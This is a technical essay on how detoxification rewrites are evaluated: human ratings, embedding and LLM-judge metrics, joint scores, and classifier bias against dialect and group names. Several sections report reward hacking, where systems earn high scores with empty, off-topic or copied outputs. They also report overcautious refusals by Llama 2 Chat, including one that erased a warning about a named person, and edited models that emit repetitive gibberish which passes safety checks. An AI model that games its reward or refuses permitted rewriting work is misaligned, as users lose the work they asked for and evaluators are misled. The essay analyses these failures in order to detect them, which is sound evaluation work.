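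Researchers check all these measures against human ratings, and raters agree fairly well about content. When Lai and colleagues asked pairs of raters to score rewrites from 0 to 100, their scores correlated at 0.86 for content but only 0.52 for style. *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) reports that raters using a five-point scale reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 on the content of detoxified sentences, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

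What the ratings mean depends on the question raters were asked. In the 2024 competition, raters saw the toxic sentence followed by the rewrite and answered yes or no to whether the meaning was similar. Most people would presumably answer no for the flipped negation and for the school. But a yes for the faithful version would be indistinguishable from a yes for one that also replaced "never" with the milder "didn't", because raters had no way to record a partial loss.

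Using an LLM judge is a cheaper way to answer the same kind of question. The content prompt that Protasov and colleagues wrote asks whether two texts have the same meaning, without mentioning detoxification, and gives two examples to show what counts. In the first, "Why do you behave like an asshole?" is labeled as having the same meaning as "Why do you act so bad?" In the second, a sentence calling a political party a gang of idiots is labeled as different in meaning from "They just dont know their stuff". The second pair may fail because the rewrite no longer mentions the party, or because ignorance is a milder charge than idiocy. If the milder charge is the reason, it is hard to see why the first pair passes. A capable model would probably reject the flipped negation and the school without any examples, but the prompt does not make clear how much softening to allow.

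### The nine-language study

Protasov and colleagues tested these measures on human ratings from the 2024 competition, which covered Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Ukrainian. The organisers picked 100 toxic sentences at random in each language and collected rewrites from 20 systems. Native speakers rated 16,600 pairs of source and rewrite, about 18 rewrites per sentence.

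For each language, the researchers calculated Spearman's rank correlation between each measure and the ratings, which is the ordinary correlation applied to ranks instead of raw scores. It is 1 if two measures put the rewrites in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Because the raters could only say yes or no, the correlation here shows how consistently a measure ranks the rewrites people accepted above those they rejected.

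The study used LaBSE in three ways: comparing the rewrite with the source, comparing it with the reference, and combining the two scores with weights of 0.4 for the source and 0.6 for the reference. Protasov and colleagues gave the reference more weight because they regarded it as a high-quality example of how to reword an abusive sentence. To their surprise, the plain comparison with the source had the highest correlation in Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, German and Hindi. XCOMET-lite and the much larger XCOMET-XXL did well across all nine languages. Even chrF was competitive in Arabic, German and Ukrainian, which suggests that many rewrites in those languages differed from their sources by only a few words.

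Protasov and colleagues nevertheless recommend XCOMET for measuring content. They suspect that the raters favoured rewrites that stayed close to the source and marked down heavier paraphrases with the same meaning. If so, the plain cosine matches the ratings partly because it has the same bias. XCOMET uses the source, the rewrite and the reference together, so they expect it to be less sensitive to superficial changes in wording.

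A bias towards copying would be a serious problem in detoxification. A copy of the source with one word deleted usually has a cosine close to 1, so a team that chose its system by this score would tend to choose one that deletes the insult or leaves a mild one in place. The Amharic rewrite of "you filth" as "you are not a good person" could easily score lower than a version that just drops the noun. The 2025 organisers told their annotators to rephrase wherever possible and to delete only as a last resort, so a score with this bias would penalise systems that follow this advice. The bias would be even more harmful in a training reward, since a model can learn to exploit it.

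It is less clear that the raters had this bias. They saw the source and the rewrite but not the reference, so a measure that compares the same two texts has a natural advantage. Staying close to the source also often preserves its meaning. Arabic and German are two of the five languages in which similarity to the toxic source agreed best with the raters, although Protasov and colleagues argue that it is not very informative in such languages, where detoxification takes substantial rewording.

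Lai and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from ratings of eight systems that made informal sentences formal or the reverse. The human references had a BLEU score of 0.29 against the source, while the systems scored between 0.47 and 0.65, so the systems copied far more of the source wording than people did. Raters gave the human references only average marks for content, below five of the eight systems. Either the human writers changed more of the content or the raters mistook similar wording for similar meaning, and these figures cannot show which.

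The best empirical support for XCOMET covers only Russian. On a separate set of rewrites by 15 systems, XCOMET-lite matched human ratings of content more closely than any other measure Protasov and colleagues tried. The recommendation seems sensible for a competition, where references exist and teams have a reason to exploit a copying bias. It is less useful to a forum or a game company, which has no human reference for a message someone has just typed.

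### Testing the measures with planted errors

A high correlation with human ratings can be misleading if the test contains only easy cases. If good systems make small, correct edits and bad systems produce garbled sentences, any measure of closeness to the source will agree with the raters, even if it cannot detect a changed fact. Pauli and colleagues suspected that existing tests had this weakness and built a new test to avoid it.

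Each source sentence has two rewrites. One changes the style a great deal but keeps the content. The other stays closer to the original wording but contains a deliberate error, such as a swapped name, a missing detail or an invented fact. For example, one source sentence is the headline "President of China lunches with Brazilian President". In the correct rewrite, the great presidents of the two countries strengthen important ties over lunch. In the faulty one, China's president enjoys lunch with the Brazilian first lady. The researchers wrote 100 of the 500 rewrites by hand, including 50 detoxifications of ParaDetox sentences, and GPT-4o-mini produced the rest. Three people rated each rewrite.

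The table shows how well each measure's scores correlated with the human ratings. BERTScore matches the words of two sentences by their embeddings, and BLEURT is a model trained on human ratings of similarity. All the measures compared the rewrite with the source.

| Measure | Five existing datasets of system output (average) | New test, all tasks | New test, detoxification only |
|---|---|---|---|
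| BLEU | 0.57 | −0.17 | −0.45 |
| Cosine (LaBSE) | 0.62 | 0.01 | −0.13 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| BLEURT | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Likelihood method (8 billion parameters) | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| LLM judge (Llama 3, 70 billion parameters) | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

On the existing datasets, all six measures look usable, and the LLM judge is no better than BERTScore. On the new test, cosine similarity is uninformative, and BLEU tends to score the wrong rewrite higher. For detoxification, neither cosine similarity nor BERTScore has a correlation significantly different from zero.

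Pauli and colleagues deliberately made the faulty rewrites resemble the source more than the correct ones did, so a measure of resemblance was bound to do badly. The test does not measure how often real systems make such errors, and 50 sentences is a small sample for detoxification. But it shows that a good cosine score is no evidence that a rewrite has kept the source's negations and names. The rewrite about the school makes the kind of error that the test contains.

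Pauli and colleagues conclude that a measure has to take the intended change of style into account. Their likelihood method does so without asking a model for an opinion. A language model calculates how probable each word of the rewrite would be under three instructions: rewrite the source in the desired style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. If pˢ, pᵖ and pʳ are the three probabilities of a word and the rewrite has n words, the score is

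C = (1/n) Σ log max(pˢ, pᵖ, pʳ).

"People" is a likely word when the instruction is to make the clinic sentence polite, so it lowers the score only slightly. "School" is unlikely under all three instructions and lowers the score more. The formula covers only words that are present, so a missing "never" can lower the score only by making the words after the gap less likely. The method came second to the LLM judge on the new test overall, but its scores did not correlate significantly with the ratings on the sentiment-change part.

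Protasov and colleagues got a different result for LLM judges in the nine-language study. In six of the nine languages, the weighted LaBSE score agreed with human ratings better than any of the six general-purpose judges they tried. Both studies included a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, so the judge's size probably doesn't explain the difference. The test material probably explains much of it, because the competition rewrites came from real systems and had no planted errors. Pauli and colleagues also told the judge which style the rewrite was meant to have, while the prompt in the nine-language study did not mention the purpose of the change. Without that information, a judge may count the removal of an insult as a change of meaning, the same weakness Pauli and colleagues found in similarity scores.

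Training can bring a judge closer to human raters. Protasov and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on human ratings, and its content scores had the highest or nearly the highest correlation with human ratings in every language except Spanish and Ukrainian. The 2025 competition used a judge of this kind, trained on 12,279 rated pairs from earlier competitions. But most of those ratings are positive, and if the raters did favour close copies, the judge will have learned to do the same. Agreement with past raters is therefore weaker evidence of a judge's accuracy than success at detecting planted errors.

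On balance, the evidence favors a strong LLM judge that is told the purpose of the rewrite over other automatic measures of content, at least in English. The judges in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and a current model would probably detect more changes in content. No automatic measure has been shown to distinguish reliably between good systems, which is the harder task. Lai and colleagues found that automatic measures agreed less with raters as the comparison narrowed to the best systems, and the leading detoxification systems now score almost the same.

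### When unrelated texts score 0.87

Even a measure that ranks rewrites correctly can mislead people who read its scores as percentages. In a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user called karmiq, in *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, compared single words using two embedding models:

| Pair | E5 | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|
| cat, mouse | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| cat, house | 0.88 | 0.26 |
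| cat, clock | 0.87 | 0.04 |

Both models rank the pairs in the same order, but E5 gives "cat" and "clock" a score that many readers would take to mean the words are nearly identical in meaning. E5's cosine scores usually fall between about 0.7 and 1.0, according to its documentation, Hugging Face's *Multilingual-E5-base*, which advises users to rely on the order of the scores instead of their absolute values.

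The cause is the temperature, a constant used in training. During training, the model compares a text with one true match and many non-matches. Each candidate gets a weight of exp(cos/τ), where τ is the temperature, and training increases the true match's share of the total weight. E5's developer used a temperature of 0.01. If the true match has a cosine only 0.05 higher than a non-match, its weight is then e⁵, or about 148, times as large. At a temperature of 0.05, the developer's stated default for the family of models that includes MiniLM, the same gap makes it only e¹, or about 2.7, times as large. With a low temperature, small gaps are enough to satisfy the training objective, so training does little to push unrelated texts far apart.

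A fixed similarity threshold may therefore exclude no detoxified rewrites at all. Discarding every rewrite with a cosine below 0.7 would be a meaningful test with MiniLM but almost no test with E5. "Things could have gone better" would probably pass with E5. An average similarity of 0.9 in a research paper can also be impressive or trivial, depending on the model.

Like E5, other measures can give unrelated sentences high scores. In *Cosine Similarity is always HIGH*, another Hugging Face discussion, users report scores of about 0.79 for unrelated sentences with a different embedding model. *Style-transfer and Paraphrase* (2020) found the same problem with BERTScore, which averaged 0.91 for paraphrases and 0.83 for random sentence pairs. Scores typically varied by 0.05 for paraphrases and 0.03 for random pairs, so a score of 0.86 could easily belong to either group. Counting shared words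 separated the two groups much more clearly, with averages of 0.43 and 0.03.

The team that produced the Hebrew data for the 2025 competition measured agreement between its annotators by embedding similarity. It obtained 0.888 with one model and 0.937 with another, and described this as strong semantic agreement. That may be true, but the scores are hard to interpret without knowing how the same models score unrelated Hebrew sentences.

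The remedy is to find out what an unrelated pair scores and measure from there. If b is the average score for unrelated pairs, the rescaled score is

s′ = (s − b) / (1 − b),

which is 0 for a typical unrelated pair and 1 for an exact copy. With "cat" and "clock" as the unrelated pair, E5's score for "cat" and "mouse" falls from 0.90 to 0.20. A developer of a rewriting system can estimate b by comparing each source with the rewrite of a different source, preferably one on the same topic. Rescaling makes a threshold meaningful, but it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. If the flipped negation scored higher than the faithful rewrite before, it still will.

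### Dialect, group names and stance

None of the standard measures separately scores whether a rewrite preserves the speaker's dialect, the names of social groups or the speaker's stance. A rewrite can lose any of these and still score high.

Suppose a system turns "Them idiots ain't never warned her" into "They never warned her". The claim is the same, so an embedding, an entailment model and an LLM judge should all score the rewrite highly. chrF would fall a little, but it would also fall if the system had corrected a few typing errors. Fluency raters could even see the loss of dialect as an improvement if they take "ain't never" for a mistake. In the 2024 competition, raters judged whether each text was intelligible and grammatical, and a rewrite got full marks if it was at least as fluent as its source.

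Group names are a different problem, because losing one does change the content. If "the damn gay couple next door never warned her" becomes "the couple next door never warned her", the sentence no longer says who the neighbours are. Most of it is intact, so similarity scores should stay high, and a rater who can only choose yes or no would probably answer yes. An entailment model might detect that the source no longer follows from the rewrite, but a legitimate removal of "idiots" would give the same result, so the score would not distinguish the two. The slot check of Babakov and colleagues could be adapted to list the identity terms in each source and count how many the rewrite keeps. A person would still have to read the failures, since a word such as "gay" can name a group or serve as an insult.

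A rewrite that loses the source's stance can have the same word overlap as one that keeps it. In "your types of examples are idiotic", CondBERT changed the last word to "very interesting" and BART changed it to "not good". Ignoring capitalization, each rewrite has seven words and shares five with the six-word source. Precision is therefore 5/7 and recall is 5/6 for both, so the compliment and the criticism get the same overlap score of 0.77.

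An LLM judge can easily tell those two apart, but its judgment of milder losses depends on which changes it has been instructed to ignore. Pauli and colleagues are right that a measure must allow for the intended change of style, because otherwise it would count every successful detoxification as a loss of meaning. But the allowance needs a limit, because a judge that treats anger or dialect as part of the toxic style will not penalize their removal, and the instruction to make a text "non-toxic" does not specify that they are separate from toxicity.

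## Why a rewrite that says nothing can score well, and how to detect it

"Things could have gone better" is a poor rewrite of "The idiots at the clinic never warned her", but it is polite, grammatical and harmless. It comes close to being a degenerate rewrite, an output that is non-toxic only because it conveys little or nothing of the source. For the complaint about the clinic, a degenerate rewrite could take any of these forms:

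- Empty text: the system returns a blank.
- Refusal: "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."
- Stock phrase: "Let's keep the conversation respectful."
- Change of topic: "The new library opens on Monday."
- Repetition: "The clinic. The clinic. The clinic."

A reader could not learn from any of these five outputs that the clinic failed to warn anyone. A toxicity classifier would probably give all five a low toxicity score, and the refusal, the stock phrase and the library sentence are also fluent. A refusal may be the right response to a text that cannot be detoxified, but the system should label it as a refusal so that nobody counts it as a successful rewrite.

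### Low toxicity is easy to achieve

Suppose a developer trains a rewriting system with low toxicity as the only reward. If T(y) is the classifier's toxicity score for a rewrite y, the reward is

R(y) = 1 − T(y).

This formula does not include the source, so a system would get the highest possible reward by always returning whichever sentence has the lowest toxicity score. A faithful rewrite can at best tie with that sentence and will usually get a lower reward, because a complaint about a negligent clinic contains more that could raise the toxicity score than a sentence about a library does. Reinforcement learning would tend to push the system towards such a sentence. Researchers call this reward hacking, where a model gets a high reward without doing the task.

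Early work on style transfer measured success in much the same way. According to *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* (2019), the only automatic measure at first was the share of outputs that a classifier assigned to the target style. Researchers added a measure of content when they realised that outputs could pass the classifier without keeping what the original said. *Style Transfer for Texts* (2019) points out that someone could easily raise this share to 100 percent by replacing every sentence that fails with one that passes.

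Language models with safety training can produce the same pattern without any such reward. Khondaker and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat, a small open model from 2023, to detoxify messages from several platforms. It often refused, and one typical reply was "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill this request as it contains inappropriate language". A classifier still labeled 97.9 percent of its outputs non-toxic, and another labeled 99.1 percent fluent. DetoxLLM, the researchers' own system, scored lower on both measures, at 95.9 and 98.4 percent.

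The sample outputs show that a refusal can erase a message's content. One message tells a company that it has invited a rapist, names the man, says that he works in its Mumbai office and points to evidence of his threats. One model's output was a refusal on the grounds that offensive language and personal attacks are unacceptable, which left out the warning entirely. In another sample, a writer swears while describing the shame of having disappointed a band. The output was a reply to the writer, with sympathy and advice on respectful language, instead of a rewrite. Such a reply is harder to detect than a standard refusal because it repeats words from the source.

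Training on human preferences may encourage empty rewrites. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lists overly cautious refusals as an example of reward hacking in chat models.

### Adding, multiplying or setting a minimum

Since low toxicity is not enough, developers combine it with similarity to the source, S, and fluency, F. The simplest combination is a weighted sum. AMEND, the system by Wang that chooses among several candidate rewrites, uses

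U = 0.55(1 − T) + 0.30S + 0.15F.

This example uses invented scores for two candidate rewrites of the clinic complaint. "The new library opens on Monday" has a toxicity of 0, a similarity of 0.1 and a fluency of 1. "The careless staff at the clinic never warned her" has a toxicity of 0.45, a similarity of 0.9 and a fluency of 0.95. Its toxicity is higher because the criticism raises the classifier's score. The table compares three ways to combine the scores.

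| Method | Library | Careless staff | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, U | 0.73 | 0.715 | Library |
| Product, (1 − T) · S · F | 0.10 | 0.47 | Careless staff |
| Minimum of 0.72 for S and 0.70 for F, then U | Rejected | 0.715 | Careless staff |

The weighted sum fails because any fluent, harmless sentence scores at least 0.70, whatever its similarity to the original. A fluent, harmless sentence that is unrelated to the original would therefore beat a rewrite with perfect similarity and fluency if the rewrite's toxicity score were above about 0.55. Wang calls this an "evasion trap". AMEND's minimums prevent it because the weighted sum only ranks candidates that pass them.

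The same problem can occur in training, because the reward that Yu and colleagues use, λ · NonToxic + Sim, is also a weighted sum. With the scores above, the library sentence would receive the higher reward whenever λ was greater than about 1.8.

Multiplying the scores means that a value near zero for any one of them ruins the total, but high scores can still offset a moderately low one. A fluent, non-toxic rewrite with a similarity of only 0.5 would score 0.50 and beat the faithful candidate's 0.47. AMEND's minimum would reject that rewrite, but among candidates that pass, lower toxicity can still outweigh a loss of meaning. With perfect fluency, a candidate with a similarity of 0.73 and no toxicity gets 0.919 from the weighted sum, while one that keeps the meaning perfectly but has a toxicity of 0.2 gets 0.89. Developers who set a minimum similarity should therefore choose a level that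 users would accept in every rewrite, because the system may often choose candidates that barely pass.

A minimum can also rule out every candidate. AMEND then accepts none of them and uses the closest one only as a starting point for repairs. This is sensible because it is better to have no rewrite than one about an unrelated subject.

A useless system can also score well if its scores are averaged before they are multiplied. *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (2020) describes a deliberately useless system that copies some of its inputs and answers the rest with random sentences in the target style. Suppose a detoxification system copies half of the toxic comments and replaces the other half with unrelated harmless sentences. If each copy scores 1 for similarity and 0 for non-toxicity, and each replacement scores the reverse, both averages are 0.5 and their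 product is 0.25, even though the product for every single rewrite is 0. When the researchers multiplied averages this way, their useless system outscored the best real ones. Multiplying the scores for each sentence before averaging solves this problem, but only five of the 23 papers they reviewed combined the scores at all.

### When the similarity score has a high floor

The product and the minimum both work only if unrelated text gets a low similarity score. If the measure gave the library sentence 0.87, as E5 did for "cat" and "clock", the sentence would pass AMEND's minimum and rank first under all three methods.

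The results of Khondaker and colleagues suggest that this could happen in practice. They measured similarity to the source with both sentence-embedding cosine and BERTScore. The last two columns of the table multiply each system's average non-toxicity and fluency by one of these measures. These are products of averages, so they are only rough.

| System | Non-toxic | Fluent | Cosine | BERTScore | Product with cosine | Product with BERTScore |
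|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 97.9% | 99.1% | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| BART trained on ParaDetox | 67.9% | 91.1% | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| DetoxLLM | 95.9% | 98.4% | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.83 |

Llama 2 Chat comes last by a wide margin on cosine similarity. On BERTScore, it almost ties with DetoxLLM and easily beats BART, although many of its outputs were refusals. Its average BERTScore would also pass a minimum of 0.72. The researchers used cosine similarity in their joint score, so their ranking avoids this problem, but a team that used BERTScore in the same formula could have wrongly concluded that refusing is a very good way to detoxify text.

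AMEND scores similarity by prompting a language model to check facts, negations and intent. This may give unrelated text a lower score than BERTScore does, but Wang does not report a score for an unrelated sentence.

### How well AMEND's minimums work

Wang's experiments provide only indirect evidence that the minimums help. On 100 ParaDetox sentences, choosing among three kinds of candidates gave a joint score of 0.589, compared with 0.539 for the best single kind. A later version, AMEND Lite, adds at most one round of repair when toxic words remain. On another 100 sentences, it scored 0.660, while a version that allowed up to three rounds scored 0.611 and masking listed words scored 0.276.

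No experiment compared the minimums with a plain weighted sum over the same candidates, so the improvement over a single kind of candidate could come entirely from having more rewrites to choose from.

The comparison with masking is also less impressive than it looks. The joint score is the product of the word-list check, the word overlap with the human reference, and a simple check of punctuation, spacing and visible deletion marks.

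| Method | Free of listed words | Word overlap with reference | Surface fluency | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 1.000 | 0.745 | 0.371 | 0.276 |
| AMEND Lite | 0.877 | 0.758 | 0.987 | 0.660 |

The two methods have nearly the same word overlap, so masking scores lower almost entirely because the visible marks it leaves reduce its fluency score. Without the fluency measure, masking would score higher than AMEND, by about 0.74 to 0.66. A score based on word overlap is therefore weak evidence that AMEND preserves meaning better than a crude filter.

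All of these results come from one compressed four-billion-parameter Qwen model, which both wrote and judged the candidates. Every test sentence contained a word from a list of harmful terms, so the experiments provide little evidence about veiled abuse. The argument for setting a minimum rests mainly on the arithmetic, which is convincing if the similarity score is meaningful.

### Copying in the 2025 competition

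Copying the source is the opposite failure to a degenerate rewrite, since it preserves the whole message and all of the abuse. It is useful for interpreting scores because it shows what a system can get for doing nothing. For the 2025 TextDetox competition, Dementieva and colleagues calculated the joint score for n texts as

J = (1/n) Σ TOXᵢ · SIMᵢ · FLᵢ,

where SIM is similarity, FL is fluency and TOX, despite its name, is higher for less toxic text. They multiplied the scores for each text before averaging, so the trick of mixing copies with random sentences would not work. The table shows some of the results.

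| Output | Nine languages with training pairs | Six languages without |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the source | 0.475 | 0.482 |
| Translation to English, detoxification, translation back | 0.481 | 0.342 |
| Deletion of listed words | 0.536 | 0.510 |
| GPT-4 with a plain prompt | 0.637 | 0.579 |
| Best system | 0.685 | 0.643 |
| Human references | 0.854 | 0.847 |

Copying the source scored almost half a point, although a useless system should score close to 0. One reason is that the organisers set TOX to 0 if the output was more toxic than the source, which a copy never is. English copies averaged 0.533 for non-toxicity and 0.892 for similarity. Measuring from the score for copying is more informative. In the nine languages with training pairs, the best system covered 55 percent of the distance between copying and the human references, and deletion covered 16 percent.

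The baseline that copies the toxic sentences unchanged scored higher than GPT-4 in Amharic (0.461 to 0.412), Tatar (0.510 to 0.468) and Hinglish (0.419 to 0.333). In Amharic it also beat the overall winner, the system by Dang and D'Elia, which scored 0.446. The team SVATS has exactly the same Amharic results as the copying baseline on every measure, which suggests that it submitted the toxic sentences unchanged, and it still finished ahead of the overall winner in that language.

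The organisers also used an LLM judge to score toxicity and content on 100 texts per language. By these scores, GPT-4 beat copying in all three languages, though only narrowly in Tatar (0.438 to 0.421). Copying still averaged 0.432 in the nine languages with training pairs, because an output as toxic as its source gets half a point for toxicity.

Some systems also scored higher than the human references when the judge rated them. In English, MetaDetox and OpenAI's o3-mini both scored 0.893, while the references scored 0.846. The gap was wider in Hebrew, where the best system scored 0.681 and the references scored 0.528. Dementieva and colleagues report that systems also significantly outperformed people in Spanish, Russian and Ukrainian.

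These results are weak evidence that machines rewrite better than people. The judge gave the human-written Hebrew references only 0.58 for content, compared with 0.91 for the best system and a perfect 1 for copies of the source. Either the human writers changed the meaning surprisingly often or the judge scored rewrites higher for staying close to the source.

The automatic score has the opposite bias, because it partly compares the human references with themselves. The references received perfect non-toxicity scores in every language, and they were bound to score perfectly on the part of the similarity score that compares an output with the reference. The automatic ranking therefore probably exaggerates the human references' lead.

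Back-translation shows how high an output can score after losing its meaning. In Tatar, these rewrites scored 0.491 on the embedding measure. Their content score from the judge was 0.085, meaning it almost never rated them equivalent to the source. The judge's score may be too low, since its training data did not include Tatar, but the gap is large enough to make the embedding score doubtful.

Dementieva and colleagues list five kinds of baseline: copying, deletion, back-translation, the fine-tuned model mT0 and prompted language models. None of them returns a blank or a stock phrase. A stock phrase such as "Let's keep the conversation respectful" would often get full marks for non-toxicity, because the organisers set TOX to 1 whenever an output was less toxic than the human reference. Its similarity score would presumably be low, and its fluency score might be too, because that score also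 depends on the source and reference. The published results don't show whether the total would be 0.05 or 0.3.

### Pseudo-detoxification in edited models

Researchers who steer language models face a similar problem. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies knowledge editing, which changes some of a model's parameters so that it responds safely to a particular harmful request. A refusal is the desired response here because there is no message to preserve.

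The study tested two editing methods on six open models with seven or eight billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. DINM compares a model's internal activity for safe and unsafe responses, finds where the two differ and changes the parameters there. FT-M fine-tunes the model without first searching for that location. Each of the 50 test items combined a harmful question with a prompt meant to get past the model's safeguards.

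Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether each response was safe. A separate program checked for severe repetition, such as one word dominating the response, phrases recurring throughout it, or a loop at the end.

After strong editing with DINM, unsafe responses almost disappeared, but Llama 3, Mistral and Ministral produced almost nothing except repetition, such as "Car. Car. Car. Car." A safety classifier accepts this response because it contains nothing harmful, even though it isn't a refusal. Dong and colleagues call this effect pseudo-detoxification. Of the six models, only Qwen2 avoided noticeable repetition with DINM, but it became repetitive with FT-M.

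The researchers then varied the strength of the edits, using five learning rates and one to 15 steps. Stronger edits generally led to fewer unsafe responses but more repetition, which is consistent with the edits damaging the model's overall ability to write. A developer who looked only at the safety score would therefore choose settings that badly damage the model.

To prevent this, Dong and colleagues counted unsafe and repetitive responses together as failures and chose the settings that produced the fewest. For Mistral, they used two editing steps instead of the ten in the first test, and a tenth of the learning rate. In another test, they edited each model for ten harmful requests in succession. The number of failures fell steadily only for Llama 2. Qwen2 got worse after more than eight edits.

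The study's program detects only extreme repetition, so a fluent but irrelevant answer would pass. Gemini agreed with human judges at least 95 percent of the time, but the researchers checked this on Qwen2, the model with the least repetition, so the result doesn't show how well Gemini judges gibberish.

These results show that a model that has stopped producing meaningful text can still get a near-perfect detoxification score from a classifier, and that adding a second, very simple check can reveal the problem. The experiments involved no rewriting, so they do not show how often rewriting systems degenerate.

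### A procedure for finding empty rewrites

A developer can catch most degenerate rewrites by using several tests with different weaknesses. Some come from published studies, while others are proposals that still need to be tried on detoxification.

The developer should first score three trivial baselines: one that copies every source, one that returns a blank and one that always returns the same polite phrase. If the polite phrase gets a joint score of 0.5, a real system's 0.6 is unimpressive. Copying has already exposed a fault in BLEU. *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer* (2021) recounts the finding that, in sentiment transfer, unchanged text got a higher BLEU score than every system that had attempted the task.

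Copying is also worth checking for during training. *SAGE* (2025) describes models that learned to rewrite search queries by returning them unchanged, since the original queries already gave good search results. The researchers reduced the reward whenever the output was identical to the input. In detoxification, a model could avoid this penalty by adding a comma, so it would be better to penalise any rewrite that keeps the abusive words.

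**Length.** The next test divides the number of words in the rewrite by the number in the source. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) shows why this is useful. A model trained to write scientific abstracts produced a very short summary that mentioned every required item. It scored eight out of eight because the scoring checked each item separately and ignored length and detail.

Dividing a rewrite's word count by the clinic complaint's eight words gives a ratio of 0 for a blank, 1.6 for Llama 2 Chat's 13-word refusal, and 0.6 for "Things could have gone better." A ratio of 0.6 might be normal for a comment full of swear words. The developer can calculate the same ratio for human references to find the normal range, then inspect rewrites that fall outside it.

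A program can detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot fulfill", ignoring cases where the source contains the same phrase. An LLM judge can look for less obvious refusals if its prompt asks whether the output rewrites the message or replies to its author. The program should also count how often a system gives the same output for different sources, which would expose a stock phrase that contains no apology. Dong and colleagues' detector covers repetition within a single output.

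Human raters need explicit rules for generic refusals and copied text. Khondaker and colleagues told their raters to give the worst of four grades to any output that refused with a generic statement or merely copied the source. A generic refusal received this grade even when the source was non-detoxifiable. Under these rules, a system gains nothing by refusing or copying. However, toxic, unfaithful and badly written outputs also received the worst grade, so the results do not show how many were refusals. Recording the reason for each bad grade would solve this.

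*STEER* (2023), a study of style transfer with reinforcement learning, trained its system on one set of measures, then scored the outputs with different measures of style, similarity and fluency. The system still beat all the others on its main task, which suggests that it had not merely exploited flaws in the training measures. A detoxification project could do the same, as long as the second similarity measure gives unrelated text a low score.

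One way to detect empty rewrites is to show a judge only the rewrite and have it pick the source from several toxic messages. If a system always returns a blank or the same phrase, its rewrites contain no information about the source, so even a perfect judge can only guess. With five candidates, guessing is right 20 percent of the time. Over 100 rewrites, it would usually produce between 12 and 28 correct answers, so a system should score far above that range.

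The wrong candidates have to resemble the source. If only the source mentions a clinic, the judge can identify it from a rewrite that preserves only the topic. For the source "The idiots at the clinic never warned her", better wrong candidates would be "The idiots at the school never warned her", "The idiots at the clinic warned her twice" and "The idiots at the clinic never paid her". The judge could then identify the source from "She got no warning from the clinic staff" but not from "The clinic let her down".

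**Questions about the source.** The last test uses questions that the source answers, such as "Who failed to warn her?" and "Did she get a warning?" A judge tries to answer them from the rewrite alone and may reply that the answer isn't there. The questions should not ask about the insult, because a good rewrite should remove it. Researchers use similar tests to evaluate automatic summaries, and the slot check of Babakov and colleagues is a simpler version for names, times and places.

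A judge can guess some answers, especially to yes-or-no questions, so the developer should also ask the questions with a blank in place of the rewrite. If the judge answers a share g correctly from the blank and a share a from the rewrite, then

(a − g) / (1 − g)

estimates how much of the tested content the rewrite conveys. With 40 percent correct from the blank and 90 percent from the rewrite, the result is 83 percent.

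Unchanged copies of the original text would do extremely well on the last two tests, so their results are meaningful only alongside a toxicity score. The table shows each test's status and what it would miss.

| Test | Status | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Copying baseline | Published, including by Dementieva and colleagues | Flaws in the scoring that favour empty text |
| Blank and stock-phrase baselines | Proposed; the 2020 study used random sentences | Faults in a particular system, since these baselines test only the scoring |
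| Length ratio | Proposed | Stock phrases and off-topic text of normal length |
| Refusal detection | Published as a rule for human raters; proposed as an automatic check | Changes of topic and vague rewrites |
| Repetition within an output | Published by Dong and colleagues for edited models | Any empty text that does not repeat itself |
| Same output for different sources | Proposed | Empty text that varies from one source to the next |
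| Scoring with unused measures | Published in *STEER* | Flaws that the old and new measures share |
| Finding the source | Proposed | Changed facts, if the source is still the closest candidate |
| Questions about the source | Proposed for detoxification | Tone, dialect and any fact that no question covers |

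## Why toxicity classifiers mistake dialect and group names for abuse

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that early toxicity classifiers gave the harmless sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score. Rewriting systems rely on such classifiers, so mistakes like this can lead them to change or remove harmless words. The risk is especially high for sentences that name a social group and sentences in a dialect such as African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak.

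### How the association forms

A classifier can learn to treat a group name as a sign of abuse even when every label in its training data is correct. People who attack gay people often use the word "gay", while most harmless comments are about something else. Dixon and colleagues trained their classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, where "gay" appeared in 3 percent of toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. The table shows these rates in an invented set of 10,000 comments, 1,000 of them toxic.

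| | Toxic | Not toxic | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments with "gay" | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Comments without it | 970 | 8,980 | 9.7% |

The word is 13.5 times as common in the toxic comments as in the others. A very simple classifier starts from the overall odds of toxicity, here 1 to 9, and multiplies them by a ratio of this kind for each word. If "I", "am", "a" and "man" are equally common in toxic and harmless comments, the odds for "I am a gay man" are

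1/9 × 13.5 = 1.5,

which is a probability of 60 percent. A more powerful classifier can take the surrounding words into account, but it needs enough harmless examples to learn when the word is innocent. With only 20 of them, a model that always treats "gay" as a warning sign makes few extra errors in training.

The imbalance depends on which words abusers use. Dixon and colleagues found a similar imbalance for "queer" and "homosexual", a smaller one for "Muslim", and none for "atheist" or "heterosexual".

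With dialect, the labels themselves can be wrong. Annotators usually see a text without knowing who wrote it, and those who do not speak the dialect may take an ordinary expression for an insult. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card et al., 2019) gives the example "I saw his ass yesterday", which in African American English (AAE) means "I saw him yesterday".

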